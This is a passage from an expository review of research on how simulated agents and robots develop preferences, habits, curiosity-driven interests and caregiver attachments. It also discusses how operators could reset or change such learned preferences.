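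### The case against a motivation module

The "Spinozist" in the title refers to the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives, as far as it can, to go on existing. He called this striving *conatus*. Iizuka and Di Paolo apply the idea to their network. They say the agent is in "tension" when its activity is changing its connections and in "satisfaction" when the connections stay the same. Conatus is the agent's tendency to remain in the satisfied states, and a change of preference is a change in what keeps it stable. The analogy is loose, since a firing rate that returns to its range may involve no more striving than a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Iizuka and Di Paolo say that the terms need not yet imply a purpose.

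The more important claim is that a preference "is not located anywhere in the agent's cognitive architecture". Robot designers often include an internal variable or a module called "Motivation" that determines what the machine pursues. Iizuka and Di Paolo object that this lets preferences shape behaviour but leaves out how behaviour shapes later preferences. They follow the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who argued in 1934 that preferred behaviour does not originate solely in either central or peripheral processes.

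Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, built an example of the kind of agent they reject. It moved left and right beneath falling shapes, catching circles when an external signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1, with a success rate above 85%. They then added a two-neuron oscillator that generated the signal internally, based on its own phase and the agent's sensor input. The agent seemed capricious, catching a circle on one trial and avoiding it on another. In their view, however, the oscillator had merely replaced a human operator and could just as well have controlled the agent remotely from another room.

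The remote-control argument is weaker than it looks, because an engineer could also put the light-seeker's four internal neurons in another room and connect them by radio. A better reason to treat the two agents differently is that the light-seeker keeps its connections steady by driving to a light, whereas nothing the shape-catcher does can alter its oscillator.

"Not located anywhere" should also be read narrowly, to mean that no single component contains the preference. Most of it is in the agent, spread over about a hundred connection strengths and ten firing rates, and the surroundings help to maintain it. The freezing test suggests that the connections carry the preference from one trial to the next, and the experimenters could reproduce a committed agent by restoring its state.

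### Who put the two regions there?

The obvious objection is that the agent could only choose between two options that Iizuka and Di Paolo had prepared. They picked the two safe ranges arbitrarily and decided which would count as A and which as B. Their scoring rule selected controllers that linked each range to one light. The agent could never have come to prefer a third thing, or to avoid lights altogether.

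The objection is correct, and Iizuka and Di Paolo accept most of it. They call the agent's autonomy "severely limited" and describe the two lights as externally provided goals. They think the next step would be an agent whose own activity created its stable regions. Froese and Ziemke take a stricter view in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). They accept that limits set by a designer or an evolutionary algorithm are useful for studying adaptation, but argue that only a system that generates its own identity, as a living body does, has goals of its own.

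Although the agent's options were fixed, its history of encounters, rather than the experimenters or the genetic algorithm, determined that it would favour light B at the 20th pair and light A at the 50th. The choice then held up under disturbance, so it meets the definition of a preference used here. But the agent has nothing at stake, because neither light does it any good once evolution is over. Darwin VII, by contrast, came to favour striped blocks because they tasted good to it. Iizuka and Di Paolo acknowledge that natural preference involves some appreciation of a choice's value, and that their model has none.

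### Habits that last by being repeated

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, dispense with the prepared regions. They compare a habit to a path across a field: people walk where the grass is thin, and walking keeps it thin. Their simulated robot has no neural network. As it moves, the software stores points called nodes, each of which records a combination of sensor and motor values and how those values were changing at the time. When the robot comes close to a stored combination again, the node steers its motors towards the same change as before. Each node also has a weight, which sets how much influence it has:

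change in weight per unit of time = −1 + 10 × closeness

Closeness is 1 when the robot's current state matches the node exactly, and it falls almost to 0 a short distance away. A node's weight therefore rises by 9 per unit of time during an exact match and falls by 1 when the robot is elsewhere. The weight holds steady if the robot is at the node about a tenth of the time. A new node that the robot doesn't revisit for 1,000 units of time keeps about 15% of its original influence.

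In one experiment without reward, a simple controller drove the robot towards a light for 100 units of time, and then the nodes took control. The robot went on approaching the light long after unvisited nodes would have faded, because each approach renewed the nodes that produced it. In another experiment, also without reward, the researchers skipped the training and filled the memory with 5,000 nodes from random walks. The robot still fell into repeated patterns, which the researchers sorted by eye into five groups. In one pattern, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the light.

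This partly answers the objection about prepared regions, since nobody designed the rounded square. But the researchers did write a rule that favours repetition of any kind. They also never tested which of two options the robot would take, so the experiments demonstrate habits but not yet preferences.

The light-seeker's preference lasts because its connections stop changing, whereas the robot's habit lasts only if the robot keeps performing it. But performing some habits eventually ends them. One robot turned in a tight loop that took it slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement.

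### Five diverging agents without bodies

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar-sounding result, in which five agents that start out identical settle into different dispositions. Each agent is always in one of four states, called calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. It has a preference number V for each state, which starts at zero, and it enters states with a higher V more often. After every step, a formula raises the current state's V if the state fits the agent's "experience" well and lowers it if it doesn't. If a state fits well early on, the agent enters it more often, which gives that state more chances to be reinforced.

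In the run that Liu examines most closely, the first agent settled into an impulsive state by step 7 and the second into a calm one around step 75. The fourth changed its dominant state twice and settled into a pessimistic one only at step 508. Liu likens this to a mid-life change of personality, but the run ended at step 600, so the final state had lasted fewer than 100 steps.

These agents have no bodies or sensorimotor loops, which Liu lists among the limitations. Their "experience" is three numbers that drift at random, whatever the agents do. Each agent keeps a running average of the group's behaviour, but the agents don't influence one another's dispositions in this simulation. Liu also had a language model speak for the agents and hold discussions among them. The five agents diverge because they receive different random numbers and a feedback rule amplifies the differences. The simulation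 is therefore a clearer demonstration of how small differences grow than of how agents learn preferences from bodily experience.

Liu also tested whether a settled disposition could be undone. At step 300, the program began to penalise each agent whenever it was in its dominant state. All 150 agents across 30 runs moved to a new dominant state, half of them within about 152 steps. The rule made this almost inevitable, because every visit to the old state now lowered that state's number.

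### Correction without a single setting

An operator could erase the preferences of one of Liu's agents by setting its four preference numbers back to zero. The operator could also overwrite the estimates for approaching red in the Q-learning robot with the coloured blocks. The light-seeking agent has no separate numbers that store its preference. It uses the same connections to reach both lights, so altering a few of them to weaken its preference for light A might also impair its ability to reach light B.

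The operator could instead restore a copy of the agent's whole state saved before the unwanted preference formed, much as the experimenters did in their restarts. This doesn't require understanding how the network stores the preference. But it erases everything else the agent has learned since then, and because the surroundings stay the same, the preference may form again.

Changing the surroundings is another possibility. *Attention is all they need* gives the human example of a new parent whose changed circumstances disrupt a smoking habit.

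*Attention is all they need* (2024) explains that the brain activity behind a habit depends on the actions it produces, which in turn depend on a fairly stable environment. Moving the lights could sway the light-seeker's choice during an open period but would achieve little during a committed one. The operator would have to run copies of the agent under varied conditions to find out which period it was in, because its ordinary behaviour looks the same in both. Keeping the surroundings constant would make any preference harder to change, and freezing the connections would preserve whichever preference the agent had at that moment.

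Habits can also depend on one another. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, describe a person's habits as an interdependent network, and call a habit bad when it consistently overrides others that the situation calls for. Egbert and Barandiaran give a simple robotic equivalent, in which a robot that habitually stays away from the light cannot form habits that develop only near it. Removing the first habit could let the robot form others, which the operator may not have foreseen.

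Switching off the habit-driven robot would stop it at once, but if its software stopped too, the nodes would keep their weights and the habit would still be there when the robot restarted. To erase the habit, the operator would have to leave the robot running and prevent the movement until the nodes had faded.

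## Curious agents: passing interests and lasting attachments

Unlike the light-seeking agent and the habit-driven robot, a curious agent gains a reward from what it keeps doing, because its program computes one from its own predictions. Those predictions improve with experience, so a toy that produces a large reward in the morning may produce none by evening. Several curious robots formed only short-lived preferences, as this would suggest. But simulated chicks and fish, whose only source of positive reward was curiosity, came to stay close to the companions they had grown up with.

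### Two ways to reward curiosity

Both rewards start from the agent's forward model. The simpler one pays the agent for the model's mistakes:

prediction-error reward = (what the agent sensed − what it predicted)²

This sends the agent to wherever its predictions are worst, which is often where it has most to learn. But some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. The second reward therefore pays for the fall in error over time:

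learning-progress reward = average error a while ago − average error now

Suppose a robot has a rubber toy that squeaks whenever the robot bites it, and a lamp that flickers on and off at random. The robot at first predicts no squeak (0) and hears one (1), so its squared error is 1. Each bite then closes 40% of the gap between its prediction and the truth. With the lamp, the best it can do is predict 0.5, halfway between off (0) and on (1), so its squared error stays at 0.25.

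| | 1st try | 2nd try | 3rd try | 4th try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: error | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Toy: fall in error | – | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Lamp: error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lamp: fall in error | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the prediction-error reward, the robot gets the most reward by biting the toy twice and watching the lamp from then on. Watching the lamp never earns it any learning-progress reward. Under that reward, the robot stays with the toy while its predictions are improving, and after a few more bites almost any new object would be more rewarding.

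Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a more dangerous case of the first problem. A robot that seeks prediction error might keep running into a wall at high speed because it can't predict how it will bounce off.

A robot rewarded for learning progress, measured as a fall in its average error, could earn reward just by switching from a hard activity to an easy one. Its error may fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without the robot having learned anything. Oudeyer and colleagues' program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this by sorting the robot's experiences into regions of similar situations and measuring progress within each region. It splits a region in two when it has collected enough examples there. To measure progress, it averages about 25 recent errors from the region and subtracts the result from the same average 15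 examples earlier. The robot usually picks the action whose region has lately shown the most progress, and sometimes acts at random.

The first test used a simulated robot with wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacted to sound. One range of sounds made the toy move at random, and a second made it jump to the robot. A third made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot could sense only that distance and had no information about the three ranges. For about 250 steps it made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on those that made the toy jump to it, the easiest result to predict. Later it concentrated on those that made the toy stop. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. It learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

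### The Playground Experiment

For their main experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The dog could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch to bite, but it couldn't walk. Five numbers set the direction, depth and strength of its movements. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected a toy in view, something in its mouth, and something swinging in front of it. Its program didn't specify which toy suited which action, or that the dog would detect a swinging toy only if it was facing that way.

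In the run described in most detail, the dog began with random actions and hardly ever bit or hit anything. Then it mostly turned its head. Next it bit aimlessly in all directions, and after that it swung its leg in the same way. It went back to looking, but now around one of the toys, which passed in and out of view. It then had two spells of biting the right toy, often successfully. Finally it turned to the other toy and hit it. Each activity peaked and then faded as the dog began to make more progress with another.

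Each run took hours, so the researchers trained a model of the playground on several thousand recorded actions and used it to simulate 200 runs. Every simulated run included a period of repeated, successful biting, and 78% included one of successful hitting. The full sequence of looking around, then aimless attempts, then successful ones appeared in 34% of runs. In some runs, the dog took up hitting before biting.

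Nobody programmed this order, but the design of the dog's movements made some orders more likely. Two numbers control looking around, three control biting and four control hitting, so the dog tends to make progress on the simpler activities first. The researchers had also stuck visual tags on the toys to make them easy to detect, and the toys came back to rest after every action.

The robot dog's interests were neither random nor fixed in advance, which meets half of the definition of a preference. The difficulty is with the other half, persistence. Oudeyer and colleagues didn't test whether the dog would return to an interest after an interruption, but success was enough to end one. Once the dog could predict what biting would do, it got no more reward for biting. To keep it biting, an operator would have to keep giving it new things to bite or add a separate reward for biting.

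Interests that fade can still be useful to an engineer. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that could reach a ball only indirectly. Its hand could push a joystick, which moved a toy crane, which could push the ball. If the robot were rewarded only for moving the ball, it would have to stumble on the whole chain by chance, which would take impractically long. Instead, it set its own goals and practised those on which it was improving fastest. It began with moving its hand, which sometimes knocked the joystick. The joystick then became the best source of progress, and practising with it led to the crane and, within a few hours, to the ball. The robot chose its goals without regard to the engineer's. It reached the ball because the ball lay at the end of a series of learnable steps, and by the same reasoning it would lose interest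 in the ball after mastering it.

Companies have begun testing self-generated rewards on larger numbers of physical robots. In September 2026, Tashan Technology and the team of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opened a robot "kindergarten" in Beijing, according to *机器人在北京上“幼儿园”* (陈, 2026). More than ten robots practise there, partly among soft play balls, and they can reward themselves when their surroundings give no immediate feedback. The project is still exploratory.

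### Play alongside a task

Most robots will have work to do as well as things to explore. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a study from Okinawa that appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, combined work with exploration. The simulated robot looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. It received commands made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 commands. The robots trained on 60 of these, and the researchers tested them on the other 120.

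The reward had three parts:

reward = task reward + curiosity + randomness of movement

Here curiosity measures how much an observation makes the network revise its internal estimate of the situation (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimates before and after), rather than raw error or learning progress. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a press release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, compares this to eating a small dark square, expecting chocolate. If it turns out to be licorice, the revision is large.

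After 60,000 rounds of training, curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, while robots without the curiosity reward managed 41%. The robots without the reward reached 80.8% after twice as much training. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time but made little difference to what the robots could eventually do. OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026) notes that curiosity helped most with complex tasks such as pushing. Curious robots still needed varied experience, since those with a vocabulary of only 48 commands carried out 29% of the commands they hadn't practised.

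Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and knocked objects over. "We didn't tell the robot to play around like a child," Tinker said in the OIST release. By the end of training, they quickly pursued the commanded goal. The play was another passing interest, but these robots also had a task reward that didn't shrink as they learned, and it continued to guide their behavior after the play faded.

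The researchers also swapped the meanings of two commands, so that a robot told to watch the magenta pillar was rewarded for going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse as they learned the verbs' general meaning, and then better again. A robot that has begun to follow a special instruction can therefore get worse at it while learning a general rule. Success on the exceptions ended at an average of 51%, ranging from 5% to 90% across robots, compared with 83% on the commands they had practised.

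### Ten virtual chicks

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, found that curious agents did not lose interest in their companions, whereas a curious robot dog had lost interest in its toys. They placed ten simulated agents, with bodies modelled on newborn birds, in a large white room. Each agent had its own neural network and saw the room through a camera in its head. It could move forwards or backwards, turn, or stay still.

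The reward at each step was

R = movement cost + 0.1 × prediction error

The penalty was −0.001 for a step forward, −0.01 for a step backward, −0.0005 for a turn and 0 for standing still. The error came from a forward model that predicted a compact summary of the next camera image. A second network learned which action to take. The program contained no reward for company, unlike the program of a robot with a built-in comfort system that a caregiver can soothe.

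Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and each episode started with the chicks at random positions. The researchers then fixed all the networks, so that nothing the chicks met could change them any more, and ran 50 test episodes. They measured grouping with the nearest-neighbour index:

index = average distance to the nearest neighbour ÷ distance expected if the agents were scattered at random

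An index of 1 means random spacing, and values near 0 mean tight clusters. The trained chicks scored 0.22, while untrained chicks that moved at random scored about 0.85. If random scattering would leave each chick 10 metres from its nearest neighbour, an index of 0.22 would put it 2.2 metres away.

Lee and colleagues had expected the chicks to group, because other chicks were the least predictable part of their surroundings. Walls and floor are easy to predict, but another chick may turn or stop at any moment, so a chick keeps its prediction error high by keeping others in view. Consistent with this account, the index rose early in training as the chicks spread out to explore, then fell as they began to seek one another out.

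This is easy in a white room, where there is nothing else to look at. The researchers repeated the experiment in a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains, and compared ten chicks raised together with ten raised apart. In the test, the chicks raised together scored 0.40. The others scored 1.19, meaning they were slightly more spread out than chance, and they largely ignored one another. Both groups had the same bodies, learning rule and reward, so the difference came from growing up with companions.

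The penalty for moving can't explain the grouping alone either. Lee and colleagues set the curiosity multiplier in the reward formula to 0.01, 0.1 or 1. At 0.01 the chicks did no better than random movers, though the penalty for moving was the same. They grouped at the two higher settings, and also with smaller and larger networks and with sharper or blurrier vision.

After training, the researchers changed how the chicks looked to one another by moving the lamp by up to 90 degrees and varying its brightness from a quarter to twice the original. The chicks continued to group. But they all looked alike, so these tests couldn't show whether a chick preferred its own companions to others.

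#### Imprinting on an object

Newly hatched birds learn what a moving object looks like just by being near it, and then follow it in preference to others. This is called imprinting. In nature the object is usually the mother, but in a laboratory it can be almost anything that moves.

To test their virtual chicks for imprinting, Lee and colleagues raised each one alone in a smaller room with a single object, which performed randomly chosen actions for ten steps each. After training, the chick started each test trial in the middle of the room, between the familiar object and one that differed only in colour or only in shape. Both objects now turned on the spot at a constant speed, so the familiar one's movement was no more interesting than the other's. Whichever object they had grown up with, the chicks spent significantly more than half their time near it, whether the alternative differed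 in colour or in shape.

This is closer to an attachment than the grouping is, because it is a preference for one particular thing and came from exposure. Another chick raised with a different object would have formed a different preference. Curiosity would be expected to produce the opposite result, since the new object should have been harder to predict.

### Fish that keep to their own group

In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) extended the work to groups and compared the results with those from living animals. They recreated the tanks and tests from two earlier zebrafish studies in a simulator, and raised artificial fish there with curiosity as their only reward.

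The first zebrafish study had followed how young fish come to swim together. A simple rule describes its results. If a fish has N₁ others on one side and N₂ on the other, then

chance of turning to the first side = p × N₁ / (N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) × ½

Here p is the share of the time the fish spends responding to others. In living zebrafish it rose from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with three fish on its left and none on its right would turn left 77% of the time (0.54 + 0.23). In the artificial fish p also rose during training, and it ended at least as high as in adult zebrafish. Zebrafish turned as readily towards one fish as towards three, as the rule predicts, but the artificial fish turned more readily towards three.

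McGraw and colleagues repeated this with four curiosity rewards. Two used a forward model's error, a third used how unfamiliar an image was, and the fourth rewarded the fish for large differences between one view and the next. All four produced grouping, so the result doesn't depend on a particular formula. It also suggests that companions may attract a curious fish just by keeping its view changing, even if they aren't strictly unpredictable.

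The second zebrafish study had tested social preference. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange artificial fish together in one virtual cup and four blue ones in another, then stopped all learning. They tested each fish by starting it between an orange shoal and a blue one. Living zebrafish in the original study had spent about 62% of their time with the kind they grew up with. Most of the artificial fish spent almost all their time with the familiar colour. When the researchers put all eight in one tank, the fish separated by colour.

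Every artificial fish was raised with others of its own colour, so it could have been seeking either what was familiar or what resembled itself. The zebrafish study separated the two and found that familiarity determined the fish's preference, whatever their own markings. Resemblance is an unlikely explanation for the artificial fish, because each had a single forward-facing camera and little chance to see its own body.

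Fish raised alone showed little or no preference for either colour. When the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength, most fish developed no preference, and the rest had weaker ones. Preferences varied in strength even among fish of the same colour, which had grown up in the same cup with the same reward. Their networks had started from different random values, and the fish had then had different encounters.

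McGraw and colleagues suspect that the artificial fish were more sociable than real ones because they had nothing else to do. A living fish also has to eat and stay in water of a tolerable temperature, and those needs would sometimes take it away from the group.

### Why the attachment lasts

The chicks and fish came to prefer the familiar, although they had learned from a reward for the unpredictable. Lee and colleagues attribute this to when learning stopped. Early in training, approaching a companion brought reward, so the chick learned to move towards anything that looked like one. The researchers lowered the learning rate steadily until it reached zero at the end of training. After that, the chick received no reward and its policy could no longer change, so it kept moving towards companions when it saw them.

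A chick in the test phase is therefore no longer curious, and its attachment is left over from an earlier period of curiosity. The chicks raised apart support this reading. They first met other chicks in the test and took almost no notice of them. If they had still been curious, they should have approached each other, because another chick should have been the most surprising thing in the field.

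Biologists call such a window a sensitive period, a limited time for learning after which a preference stays fixed. Imprinting in birds depends on one that opens soon after hatching. Neural networks don't have sensitive periods unless someone adds them, and here the researchers did so through the learning rate. This let them decide when each agent's attachment would become permanent, and they determined who the agent would become attached to by choosing its companions.

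Lee and colleagues write that if learning stays on, the agents "will continue to seek unpredictable experiences". McGraw and colleagues likewise list two conditions for social behaviour, growing up among other agents and an end to learning. Both statements follow from how the reward works. But neither study reports an experiment in which learning continued, and in both, the agents had begun to group while they were still learning.

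That suggests separating staying in company from staying loyal, which the researchers treat together. To an agent that seeks prediction error, a companion it can never quite predict stays rewarding, like the flickering lamp. Such an agent might remain with its group as long as nothing nearby was harder to predict. But it would have no reason to choose a familiar companion over a stranger, and some reason to choose the stranger. On this reading, curiosity is enough to bring the agents together, and they become attached to their companions when learning ends. One could test this by keeping the learning rate constant and adding fish of the other colour late in training.

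The choice of curiosity reward probably matters as well. None of the chicks or fish received a reward for learning progress. An agent rewarded this way would gain nothing from a companion it already predicted well or could never learn to predict. Oudeyer and colleagues designed this reward to keep robots away from things like the lamp, but it might also keep them from forming groups.

Stopping all learning makes an attachment very durable, but it also rules out the gentlest way of changing it, which is further experience. If an orange fish joined the blue ones after its network was frozen, neither time among them nor being switched off and on again would alter its preference. An operator would have to restart learning, and the curiosity reward would then favour whatever was least predictable, which might not be the companions the operator intended. Freezing a deployed robot's learning would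 likewise preserve its attachments, along with any mistakes it had learned.

Later work on curious fish takes a different approach to stability. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* describes a simulated zebrafish with two memories, one that keeps up with current experience and a fixed one that holds expectations about how the world should work, such as that moving the tail moves the body through the water. The program computes its intrinsic reward from the mismatch between them. When the researchers made swimming useless, the fish repeatedly struggled, went still for a while and tried again, as living zebrafish larvae do, although they had not trained it on recordings of real fish. Because one memory never changes, the agent can keep learning without losing its point of reference. A fixed memory of particular companions might keep an attachment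 stable in a similar way, but this experiment didn't test social preferences.

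## Robots that attach to a caregiver

The virtual chicks grouped together although their program contained no reward for company. Other roboticists have built in a response to company, modeled on human infants. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory in the 1950s and 1960s, described an infant's tie to its main caregiver as a control system. Distress makes the infant seek the caregiver, whose presence calms it, and it then goes back to exploring from what Bowlby called a secure base. Mary Ainsworth turned this into a laboratory test, the Strange Situation, in which a child about one year old meets a stranger and its caregiver leaves the room and later returns. *A coupled-oscillator model of human attachment dynamics* (Htet, Jimenez-Rodriguez and Gagliardi, 2024) describes the typical patterns. A securely attached child repeatedly wanders off and comes back, an ambivalent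 child stays close, and an avoidant child explores and pays the caregiver little attention.

### Arousal and comfort

Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues gave a simplified version of Bowlby's attachment system to a Sony AIBO, the robot dog used in the Playground Experiment (*Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, 2012). They left out fear of strangers and distress at separation, and kept the part in which a caregiver calms an overwhelmed infant.

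The robot stood on a play mat among toys, and its task was to learn what its sensors picked up there. One neural network tried to recall each pattern of sensor readings from memory, and another sorted the patterns into categories. An unfamiliar pattern makes the first network recall badly and the second change its connections, so the program combines the two:

stimulation = (recall error + change in the category network) / 2

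Arousal is a running average of stimulation, which a person can bring down. The update rules are simplest in a later version for the humanoid Nao, which Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) describe in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*. When comfort is 0.1 or less, stimulation drives arousal:

arousal ← (5 × arousal + stimulation) / 6

When comfort is above 0.1, it takes over:

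arousal ← arousal − 0.6 × comfort

Comfort builds up while the robot detects a face or a touch on its head, and fades afterwards:

during contact: comfort ← (τ × comfort + touch + face) / (τ + 1)

after contact: comfort ← β × comfort

A larger τ makes comfort build up more slowly, and a β closer to 1 makes it last longer. The Nao's behaviour depends on two arousal thresholds. Below 0.4, it moves on to look for something new. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it stays where it is and learns what is in front of it. At 0.6 or above, it searches for a human face. The AIBO behaved in much the same way, but also barked when its arousal peaked suddenly.

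The designers therefore built in the need for comfort, the things that satisfy it and the search for a person. The robot formed its memory of the toys through experience, and that memory determined which toys it still treated as new.

### Attentive and inattentive caregivers

In the first experiment with the AIBO, an experimenter played two kinds of caregiver, for ten runs of ten minutes each. The attentive caregiver answered every call the robot made. The inattentive one stroked the robot a few times at the start and then left it alone. The robot learned the mat better with the attentive caregiver. Its average recall error was 0.35, compared with 0.65 with the inattentive one.

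The neglected robot spent much of its time moving its head in search of a face. This turned its camera away from the toys and gave it more of the room to learn. Hiolle and colleagues add that the effect depends on networks that need to see a pattern several times, and that a robot able to learn at first sight would not have shown it. Part of the caregiver's contribution was to cut short the search that the designers had programmed. They didn't test a robot without this search, and such a robot might have learned well alone.

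In the Nao experiments, a program replaced the human caregiver and answered every call after one second. The robot sidestepped along a table of coloured objects, using either the "needy" setting (β = 0.7, τ = 3) or the "independent" one (β = 0.95, τ = 8).

Suppose a brief pat leaves either robot with a comfort of 0.2 and an arousal of 0.65. The needy robot's arousal drops to 0.53 and then 0.45. By then its comfort has faded below 0.1, and stimulation again determines its arousal. It has stopped searching for a person but is still aroused enough to stay and learn. The independent robot's arousal drops to 0.53, 0.42 and then 0.31, so it walks on.

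Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero ran each robot ten times at a table with few objects and ten times at a crowded one. With few objects, the two robots kept a similar pace, although the needy one called for help far more often. At the crowded table, in the runs they describe, the independent robot took 140 seconds to go along the table twice and the needy robot took 170. They conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. The evidence that the needy robot learned more is indirect, since they infer it from long stops during which arousal fell rather than from a test of what each robot remembered.

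### How people responded to a needy robot

Hiolle and colleagues also took two versions of the AIBO to the Science Museum in London. Twenty-one adult visitors spent three minutes with each version, without knowing how they differed, and rated both on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Needy | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 |
| Ease of interaction | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 |
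| Own willingness to help | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Robot's autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 |

All these differences were statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, people also cared more for the needy robot, but the touch sensors give little support for this. They registered somewhat more contact with the needy robot, a difference that could easily have been chance. On video, however, visitors less often handled the needy robot roughly or held it back.

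It is also unclear whether visitors liked the robot's need for them or just its quicker reactions. Hiolle and colleagues suggest a comparison with a robot that explores at random, which would help separate the two explanations. Three minutes is also too short to show how people would get on with such a robot at home. *The robot that stayed* (2025) describes a nine-week trial of a humanoid in a primary school, where the children were very excited at first but played with it less and less. By the eighth week they treated it as an ordinary member of the class.

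### Learning how attentive a caregiver is

So far the robots learned about toys and nothing about the people who comforted them. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero added one number, R, that estimates how responsive the caregiver is. It starts at 0.5, and the program updates it whenever the robot is searching for a person:

if comfort arrives: R ← R + 0.03 × (1 − R)

if it doesn't: R ← R − 0.03 × (1 − R)

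R then sets how long comfort lasts, through β = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − R), and τ changes in the same direction. The robot therefore becomes needier with a responsive caregiver and more independent with an unresponsive one. The researchers tested this in five runs with a human caregiver. In the run they describe, the caregiver answered every call for about two and a half minutes, and the robot drifted towards the needy setting. The caregiver then ignored two calls, and the robot drifted back. When the caregiver comforted it again, the comfort lasted longer and the robot explored more.

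The designers chose the direction of this change, and it doesn't fit Bowlby's account well. He expected an infant with a responsive caregiver to gain the confidence to explore, but this robot asks for more help.

In *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020) tested a related design in which 26 people interacted with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot's comfort level rose in company and fell when it was alone. If comfort dropped below a quarter of the maximum, the robot called for attention. If nobody came, it withdrew for 20 seconds, restored its own comfort and became more tolerant of neglect. At first it called after about a minute and a half alone, but after two such changes it could wait seven and a half minutes. Too much company had the opposite effect and made it turn away for a while.

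Each person had two 12-minute sessions with iCub, one with this adaptation and one without. During the middle third of each session, they also had to work on a number puzzle. The robot's comfort crossed a limit 68 times, 66 of them because of neglect. All but two people answered the robot's calls at least once, so nearly everyone adjusted to the robot, whether or not it was adapting to them. Few could tell the sessions apart. About three-quarters preferred the second session, whichever version it was, probably because they had learned how to play with the robot by then.

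A robot can also show an attachment style without any history of care. Htet and colleagues used two small animal-like robots, one as the child and one as the caregiver. Each alternated between approaching and exploring, and two settings determined how strongly each robot's need affected the other's. In the mathematical model, raising the "ambivalence" setting puts the two needs out of step, so the caregiver is unavailable when the child needs care. Raising the "avoidance" setting eventually leaves both exploring all the time. The researchers chose these settings, whereas a real child's attachment style is thought to depend partly on how its caregiver has behaved.

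### Does the robot seek a particular person?

An infant directs its attachment behaviour at "one or several specific individuals", as Hiolle (2015) writes in *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction*. The AIBO and the Nao could not do this, because their software detected faces but didn't recognise them. A pat from a stranger worked as well as one from the experimenter, and any museum visitor could comfort the AIBO at once. Changing its caregiver would not have affected the AIBO, because it had no bond with a particular person. The virtual chicks came closer to an attachment than these robots did, even though the robots had a built-in attachment system.

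An earlier robot, described in *Developing Sensorimotor Associations Through Attachment Bonds* (Hiolle and Cañamero, 2007), looks more promising. This wheeled robot imprinted on whoever was standing in front of it when it was switched on, then learned to follow that person without being programmed to do so. It began with random links between three situations (too near, too far and about right) and two movements, forward and backward. It strengthened a link when the movement brought it nearer to its preferred distance and weakened the link when the movement took it further from that distance. If the experimenter stepped towards it very quickly, the correct link weakened at first, because the robot ended up further from its preferred distance even though it was backing away. The link recovered once the robot caught up.

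The robot had imprinted on a pair of readings from its infrared distance sensors rather than on a particular person. If someone else had taken that person's place, the readings would have been much the same and the robot would have followed them instead. It had learned to prefer a certain distance and how to maintain it. The learning rate for that distance shrank until the value became fixed, which created a sensitive period much like the one Lee and colleagues gave their chicks.

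Blanchard and Cañamero (2005), in *From imprinting to adaptation*, had already questioned whether imprinting should be permanent. In their design, the robot starts with an imprint, but later experiences of comfort and distress with a human can change what it seeks. Of these designs, this one is the most relevant to a change of caregiver, because a new person could gradually replace the old one. However, the design is not evidence that a bond with one person survived or ended when another took over.

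### A new owner, or a reset

The adaptive Nao would be easy to hand over to a new owner. The new owner could comfort it immediately, and only R would carry over from the old relationship. If an attentive owner had left R at 0.9, about 16 seconds of unanswered searching would bring it back to 0.5, with an update every 0.3 seconds. An engineer could also set R to 0.5 directly without changing what the robot has learned about objects, because separate networks store that, whereas the light-seeking agent could not be corrected so cleanly.

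The imprinted robot would need only a restart in front of the new owner. Imprinting began when the experimenters switched the robot on, so a restart would replace the old distance, unless the software had saved it.

Tanevska and colleagues had half their participants meet an iCub that adapted to them and then one that had gone back to its original values, which was in effect a reset. These participants' ratings of how close they felt to the robot did not fall. They noticed no loss after twelve minutes of adaptation, though they might after months of it.

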